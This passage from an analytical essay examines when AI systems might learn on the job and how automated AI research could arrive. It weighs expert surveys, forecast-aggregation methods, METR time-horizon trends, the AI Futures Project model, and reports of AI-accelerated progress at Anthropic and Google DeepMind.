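If lessons do have to be trained into the weights, developers face the same problem as with Composer, because one user's corrections are far too few to train on. Cursor's autocomplete model avoids this problem by learning from more than 400 million requests a day, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, but this works only because all users teach it the same lesson about which suggested edits people accept.

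One possible way out is on-policy self-distillation. After a working session, the model attempts a task without the record of that session. A copy that does have the record looks at the attempt and assigns its own probabilities to each next word. Training then moves the first model towards the second by reducing

$$\sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to word $t$, $c$ is the record of the session, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The accounts agent would come to book the supplier's credit notes correctly without a note to remind it. Nobody has to mark the work, and the model gets a signal at every word instead of one grade at the end. The method can pass on only what the copy understood from the record, though, so if Byrnes is right about eigenvectors, it would have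 nothing to pass on.

Patel also imagines a model that uses large amounts of computing power to "dream", meaning that it builds a simulation of the workplace and practises in it. Javed wants something similar, a simulator that the agent builds and corrects whenever it doesn't match reality. Patel calls his version much more speculative, since a workplace is harder to simulate than a board game.

### Automating the researcher first

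In his reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that learning on the job matters but expects very capable AI sooner than Patel does. He expects AI to become superhuman at programming and then to automate AI research, with algorithmic progress speeding up at each stage. Flexible learning, which feels like a problem for the 2030s, would then arrive later in the same year. An AI company would not need a model that can do every job to start this process, because a model that can do AI research could invent one.

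In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". People have failed to solve the problem for most of a century, he wrote, yet the automated researcher was supposed to solve it without a child's basic learning abilities. He also thought that companies would not be paying to train models on PowerPoint slides if they expected to automate research soon. But companies that expect this could still train models on slides because it brings in money in the meantime.

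Patel's main objection depends on whether AI research requires learning on the job. By his own criterion, much of that research suits current methods unusually well, because an experiment on a small model produces a score and a developer can rerun it from the same starting point as often as the budget allows. Choosing which line of research deserves a year's work suits them less well, because nobody can rerun the year.

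By November 2026 Patel, the best-known advocate of the argument, no longer treated it as a reason to expect a long wait. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and what that progress implied for AI research. He has not given up his premises. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that models' missing learning abilities make them less productive at work. The two views are compatible, since a model could be a poor office worker and an excellent AI researcher.

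### Proofs, essays and shops

*Why we need continual learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues there is a strong case that genuine discovery, such as new mathematics, requires a model to update its weights after deployment. Results from 2026 partly test this claim. In September, 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. As far as outsiders know, the AI systems involved did not learn on the job the way a person does. Agents built on models with fixed weights also finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

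The agents clearly did valuable original work without human-like continual learning, but they had help. OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, so people were supplying part of the shared memory. Byrnes could also fairly answer that a proof is not a new field, and that 88 hours is too short to test a claim about years of building concept on concept.

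Progress is slower where results are hard to check. Zvi's newsletter of 26 November, which reported the Riemann proof, also described AI as still remarkably bad at writing. This is weak evidence for Patel's view that AI is held back by poor memory, because a decent essay takes an afternoon, not six months of learning on the job. AI may do badly at a task because the results are hard to check or because the task requires remembering what was learned earlier. These explanations are easy to confuse, so it helps to sort the cases by both.

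| | Little local knowledge needed | Much local knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check and repeat | Famous proofs, day-long software tasks: strong results | Questions about an unfamiliar database: limited gains from experience |
| Hard to check or repeat | Essays, designs for new tests of AI: weak results | Running a shop: mixed results |

How easily work can be checked and how much experience agents have with it both seem to affect how well they do it. Agents learn an unfamiliar database less well than they prove theorems, though both are easy to check, and they don't write good essays despite having plenty of experience with them. The evidence about databases comes from models released in the first half of 2026 and is the thinnest of the four. Patel's argument holds up best for jobs that need a lot of local knowledge, and AI research may need less of it than most.

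### Three orders of arrival

Learning on the job might come first, while people still direct AI research. In Patel's sketch of late 2027, an agent works beside someone for a week, the person approves the result, and what the agent learned goes into the shared model. AI would then improve mainly through use, and a lesson from one firm could reach every copy. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* supports this order by arguing that methods based on weights may be closer than most people assume. Outsiders would probably notice early signs in ordinary products. A user's correction would still hold months later without a saved note, and an experienced copy of a model would increasingly outperform a reset copy in the same job.

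Alternatively, automated research might come first and produce continual learning soon afterwards, as Kokotajlo expects. The early signs would appear inside AI companies, where agents would run research projects for months without staff moving ideas between them, and continual learning methods would begin to improve much faster than before. If agents took over the research but those methods did not improve faster, Patel's objection of December 2025 would have been right.

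The last possibility is that long contexts, notes and frequent new versions are enough for most jobs and for research, so that human-like learning comes late or never matters much. Zvi and Lambert are closest to this view. If it is right, each new model should gain more from its saved notes than the one before it, even in work that leaves little written record.

Whether automated AI research or continual learning comes first seems more important than whether AI needs continual learning in principle. The evidence as of late 2026 leans towards automated research coming first, because so much of that work is easy to check and repeat. For a long time, however, outsiders could mistake this for a world in which notes are enough, since fixed models with notes keep improving in both cases. Patel's example of a video editor would help distinguish the two. If fixed models with good notes come to match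 an editor who has been in the job for six months, notes were enough. If they keep failing at that job while taking over more and more AI research, AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job, and the systems already doing that research are the most likely to develop it.

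## Forecasts from expert judgement

Forecasters cannot measure how long it will take to build an AI system that keeps learning, so they often start by asking experts. Expert estimates for continual learning range from 2026 to about 2040. Before using any of these estimates, it helps to know who gave them, exactly what they were asked, and how accurate similar people were on past forecasts that can now be checked.

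### How forecasters collect opinions

The best-known survey went to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the person who led all four rounds, argues that the survey's method is more robust than critics think. The 2024 round had over 1,000 respondents, all of whom had published at leading conferences. Choosing published researchers is a sensible way to find people who understand the technology, but a researcher who specialises in medical imaging may never have thought hard about when AI will be able to run an office.

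Framing the same event differently can move estimates of its date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the second question covering economic deployment as well as capability. But deployment seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap if machines are already better than people at every task. Respondents probably imagined different scenarios when answering the two questions. Their answers were also unstable. Since the previous year's survey, the first median had moved 13 years closer and the second 48 years closer.

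The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly so that outsiders can see how their forecasts change and score them later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so someone who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of dates.

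Questions put to panels can also be hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and 28% to a slow one, but a reader objected that this misreported the answers. It is also hard to judge whether the rapid scenario has happened, because it combines several achievements. In it, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. AI has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem but still writes poor essays, so people with complete information could disagree about whether such a scenario had come true.

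Anyone can forecast on platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which keep score. This rewards accuracy, but mostly on questions that close soon, because few people will work hard for points they might receive in 2035. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. Those questions cover AGI as a whole, so they give no separate date for learning or memory. Narrower forecasts are easier to settle but may not measure the ability in question. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), one contributor gave an 80% chance that the context windows of leading models would stay at around a million tokens through 2026. Anyone can check that on 31 December 2026, but window size alone doesn't show how well a model learns.

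AI systems have recently begun making forecasts too. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system that splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. An AI system has now ranked above superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records at predicting world events, on questions from prediction markets. But an AI forecaster asked when a system that keeps learning will arrive would have to rely largely on what people have already published, so its answer would add less independent judgement than the benchmark result suggests.

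Most of the dates for continual learning come from public statements. The people who make them have often thought about the subject for years, and some see unpublished research. They also have an interest in what they predict. A company gains when investors believe its main technical problem will soon be solved, and a commentator gains readers with a striking date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also note in the same review that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so interests don't explain all the disagreement.

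### A small survey on continual learning

In 2026 a group writing a series of essays on continual learning sent questions and excerpts from its drafts to AI safety researchers. Ten replied, and one asked to keep their own answers unpublished. The others included staff of METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, as well as two doctoral students at the University of Toronto. Every question was optional, so the forecasting questions had only six or seven answers each. The group called the survey fairly low-effort.

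Five of seven respondents put the chance of learning agents being in wide use within three years below 50%, and three of them put it below 30%. Four of six put the chance that the first transformative AI will be a learning agent above 50%, and three of them put it above 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI able to do, on its own, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The two results are compatible because a respondent could expect transformative AI to take more than three years, or to appear inside an AI company well before it is widely used.

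The numbers are too small to say what safety researchers as a group believe. Suppose the whole field were evenly split on the first question. Seven people picked at random would still produce five or more answers below 50% with a probability of

$$\frac{21+7+1}{128} \approx 23\%$$

These seven were not a random sample, either. They had agreed to answer questions about continual learning and had just read arguments for taking it seriously.

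The spread of answers is more informative. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Some of this spread came from the definition. Two comments were based on reading it as requiring changes to a model's weights, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skill files, and one respondent thought it too loose to support a forecast. But the respondents also disagreed about the facts. One expected a wait of 10 to 15 years, while another thought learning systems might be much closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through common code and skill files.

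### Dates with names attached

| Forecaster | Claim | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | December 2025: continual learning probably "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Looks too early, though nobody agreed on a test |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026: skills and context will mostly solve it, well enough, and this will be clear within the year | The methods are in wide use, but people still dispute whether they are good enough |
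| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025: 50% by the end of 2028 for learning on the job as a person does | Open; his newer forecasts imply an earlier date |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025: an even bet on 2032 for the same ability, in any white-collar work | Open; his newer forecasts imply 2030 or sooner |
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025: about a decade to fix the faults of agents, including their lack of continual learning | Open until about 2035 |

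Douglas's forecast has the earliest deadline. It will have come true if persistent notes and Cursor's frequent updates count as satisfying. By Patel's standard, it has not been met, with less than four weeks left. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as a future ability and gave no new date. Douglas and an Anthropic colleague had also told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an AI "Go do my taxes" and leave it to collect the receipts and chase missing invoices. Patel's own 50/50 date for this was 2028.

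Karpathy's ten-year estimate is for fixing a list of faults that also includes weak intelligence and poor computer use, so continual learning could arrive well before the last fault is fixed. According to Transformer, he has also said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. This is hard to convert into a date because nobody knows how often such papers appear.

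Kokotajlo and Patel have both since revised their forecasts for AI capabilities broader than continual learning. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he, Lifland and their colleagues thought one would probably arrive in 2027. His date for continual learning always assumed that automated research would produce it within months, so that date should be earlier too. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel as now predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Taken literally, "every field" includes video editing, and a first-rate editor learns a client's taste, so his 2032 bet would be at least two years too late by his new forecast.

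In his 2025 reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to be fully automated before any AI system could learn on the job from as few examples as the best people need. His median date for "things going crazy" was also about 2032.

Other forecasts from 2026 are about AI in general and mention learning only in passing, if at all:

- Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one chance in three to superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
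- The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
- Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work. It names memory as one thing that could cause a delay, if "hackish scratchpads" turn out not to be enough.
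- Dario Amodei gave 90% to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, in Zvi's account *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei doubts that learning the way people do will matter much for this.

Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop. This forecast bears more directly on learning, because Patel regards the speed at which people master an unfamiliar game as one of the main differences between them and current AI. Beating the games would show that this difference had gone only if the AI needed about as little practice as people do.

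### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, compares his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

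| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
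| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. A year after the survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a much closer forecast, a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, and the event came within ten months. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such results in July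 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model at 4% is further along than it looks.

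Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey that asked where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were about right for a test of AI research skills, somewhat low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking. The median respondent expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, writing in August 2025, expected for the end of 2026. Both forecasts were informed, so the answer depends heavily on who is asked and how.

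Todd's scoring is informal. He chose the questions, marked his own answers, and counted hits and misses without a formula that rewards accurate probabilities. The misses are also not fully independent. Forecasters who underestimate how fast models improve will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so five misses may reflect one mistake. Still, experts with very different outlooks also report underestimating the pace of progress. Christiano says in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that his most obvious error was that things moved "way faster than I anticipated".

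### From benchmarks to a missing ability

If experts expected progress on FrontierMath to be slower than it was, their dates for continual learning may be too late as well. The mathematics result is the best argument for this because it showed more than a rising score. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but AI crossed it in about a year. Many researchers had considered original insight a missing ability, much as they now consider learning on the job.

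However, a crude version of this argument already looks doubtful. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach the top of FrontierMath in about five years, but it took 13 months, a quarter of that time or less. Patel's June 2025 bet put learning seven years away. Shortening that by the same factor gives a date no later than about March 2027. Yet at the end of November 2026, Patel said of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

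Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than when an AI system will be able to learn a job over six months. A benchmark has a score from the day it appears, the score usually rises, and developers can train on similar problems because a computer can check the answers. The forecaster only has to estimate how fast the score will rise. Nobody has a comparable record of progress for learning a job, and forecasters may be wrong about whether present methods will produce that ability at all.

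Forecasts about ordinary work have a more mixed record. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, argues that popular forecasts even overestimate progress on such work. It compares them with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart. The critique includes little about Anthropic, which has released less data, and a few months of data from one company is limited evidence. But messy work inside a company is closer to Patel's video editor than FrontierMath is.

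Optimists about learning have also been wrong, probably including Douglas. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic but not in general. The record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that puts continual learning decades away, because forecasts of that kind did worst. It also justifies moving a date like 2032 somewhat earlier, but not by the factor that would have corrected the forecasts for mathematics.

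### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose three people give 5%, 40% and 75% to a learning system arriving by some date. This is as wide a spread as in the survey of safety researchers. The simple average is 40%. Another common method first converts each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then takes the geometric mean of the odds:

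$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25}\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.47$$

Odds of 0.47 correspond to a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32%. The result is lower because this method gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. An answer of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, is further from even odds than an answer of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

Averaging the three forecasts makes sense when the forecasters hold rival theories and nobody knows whose is right. One may think continual learning needs a new kind of network, while another thinks good notes are enough. If each of the three is equally likely to have the right theory, the chance of arrival is the average of their forecasts, 40%.

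The geometric mean of the odds suits forecasters who share a theory but weigh the evidence differently, and whose extreme answers are deliberate. It also updates consistently, because evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor multiplies the combined odds by that factor too. If a new result doubles everyone's odds, the three forecasts become about 10%, 57% and 86%, and their geometric mean rises to 49%, the same as doubling the old combined odds. The average doesn't have this property. The three new forecasts average 51%, but doubling the odds of the old 40% average gives 57%.

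One careless answer can dominate a geometric mean. If the first forecaster had typed 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would fall from 32% to 11%, while the average would fall only to 38%. The average is therefore safer for a survey that its own organisers call low-effort. The median is safer still against a single odd answer, though it ignores how far the other answers are from it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that switching to the median has a large effect on the combined forecast, but expresses very low confidence that the switch is an improvement. It expresses far more confidence that a survey's headline should show the range of answers.

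No formula can usefully combine forecasts of different events. The median of the five dates in the table above would be 2028, but it would combine forecasts of a "satisfying" solution, a human-like learner and a fix for everything wrong with agents.

The right way to combine forecasts also depends on whether the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose three people each start at 50%, then see something that doubles the odds, so each says 67%. Someone who knows everything they saw should multiply the original odds by eight and say 89% if the three pieces of evidence are unrelated, but should still say 67% if all three people read the same report.

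The revisions of November 2026 look more like the second case. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest single source, and Christiano calls it the main reason for his latest update. METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks, and they concluded that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that the people raising the alarm are closely connected. For example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so its report is only indirect evidence about AI systems learning a job.

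## Forecasts from trends and from models of AI progress

Some forecasters extend a measured trend instead of asking for opinions. Learning on the job has hardly any trend to extend, because the benchmarks that try to isolate it date from 2026. So they start from measures of general ability and infer when AI will be able to do everything a skilled worker does, including learning. The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon.

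### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the human time $h$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(h/H)^{\beta}}$$

$H$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. These are hours of human work, and the model may finish much faster.

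Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes METR's first results, which covered 170 tasks and 13 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth looked faster after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026. By then the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

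*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that METR's growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time, but outsiders lack the data to check.

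Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed the two-to-30-minute range some time ago, so a growth rate that includes that period may be too high for forecasting later progress.

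### Extending the line

If the horizon now is $H_0$ and it doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

With $H_0 = 27$ hours and $d = 3.6$ months, the horizon after one year is $27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 272$ hours. With $d = 7$, it is only about 89 hours. To get a date, a forecaster solves the formula for $t$. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so at the faster rate

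$$t = 3.6\times\log_2\frac{167}{27}\approx 9.5\ \text{months}$$

Counting from 20 November 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (80 hours) | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

If the true starting horizon were 2.3 times lower, every date in the middle column would be only about four months later. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes, and for a year-long horizon the two columns are already 21 months apart.

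In 2025 METR projected that the horizon would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. Even the slower column now gives an earlier date, because progress since then has been faster than the old trend. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025 would have given about seven hours by November 2026. The measured horizon was nearly four times as long, though it was measured on different tasks.

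### What a month-long task would show

A model that could do a month's work would have to keep a large project consistent, notice its own mistakes, and use in the fourth week what it learned in the first. This requires a kind of learning that relies on the context window and notes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

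A score on a month-long software project would not show whether an agent retains what it learned after the project ends. An agent that finished and then forgot everything would score the same as one now much better prepared for the next project. Testers could distinguish the two by giving each agent a second month-long project in the same codebase and comparing its results with those of a copy without the first month's experience.

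METR's tasks also differ from jobs in ways that METR lists, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require care with a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace many workers. That goes too far, since the tasks resemble work that programmers now give to AI agents every day. But the objection is fair for the video editor's job, which requires pleasing one particular person over many months.

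### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a three-stage model that uses such trends to estimate when more capable AI will arrive. In the first stage, AI does a growing share of programming until it reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The second stage concerns research judgement, or skill in choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' judgement is worth about four times a typical researcher's. In the third, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI.

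A quantity called effective compute links the stages. It is the computing power used in training, scaled up to reflect better methods. A developer who finds a way to get the same result with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute with the same hardware.

The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead came to see serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, which can change the forecast date greatly. In August 2026 they added two more methods. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software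 engineers.

An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of this method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of the excess every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The waiting time is then

$$t = 5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\ \text{months}$$

which gives May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present value matters far more. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and starting there moves the date to spring 2030.

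All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the outputs, which makes the agreement more credible. But the methods are not fully independent, because he supplied all the guesses and the methods share assumptions about how effective compute will grow. The group conceded that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

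The group updated its December 2025 forecasts in April 2026, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August it moved its forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. It also accounted for the time needed to retrain a model with new methods, which made a very fast third stage less likely. Lifland set his own dates later than the forecasting model's to allow for unknown limitations. By November he and his colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi put the chance of that somewhat below 50% and warned against treating 2027 as the expected case.

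The August version has no separate term for continual learning but includes it indirectly through coding uplift, because an agent that forgets a project's history saves its engineers less time. Halstead makes a similar point about AI's poor reasoning habits and misaligned behaviour. These problems have already reduced uplift, so the trend should reflect them, but uplift could grow more slowly if progress on them lags behind technical skill and they become the limiting factor. The same would be true of continual learning.

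The model also has a later milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those experts learn on the job, so any date for this milestone implies that AI will have effective continual learning by then. The only support for this in the model is the general expectation that much faster research solves such problems.

### Two companies, two rates of progress

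If AI research is already getting faster, the change should be visible inside AI companies. METR, which worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was less certain in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

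The calculation included three unreleased models that were better than anything the public could use. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but stressed the uncertainty. People still directed the work, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

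Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even accurate answers could fit a company that was only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half the work 12 times faster and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

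$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}\approx 1.85$$

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. METR also warned that its benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

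Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking most of METR's reasoning. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote about 100 pages after seeing internal test scores, training data and surveys and holding about 15 interviews. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suit a company that was about to sell shares. Still, METR was free to contradict Anthropic, and it judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group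 says*.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

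The two statements from Google can both be true. AI could be doing a growing share of the work that keeps progress steady, while other sources of progress become harder to exploit. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer results than October's. The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain, though it may partly reflect different starting points. Anthropic was catching up with the leaders for much of the period, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of its acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI, so it cannot confirm or rule out METR's figure of 80%. The case for a doubling at Anthropic is reasonably good, but it covers only one company and is weak evidence of how fast the whole field is moving.

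### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

On ordinary work inside AI companies, agents are reliable only for short tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, or roughly six to nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100.

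A constant gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold increase takes about 18 months. Naam's more damaging claim, based on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% figure, is that the gap is widening, which would make the delay keep growing.

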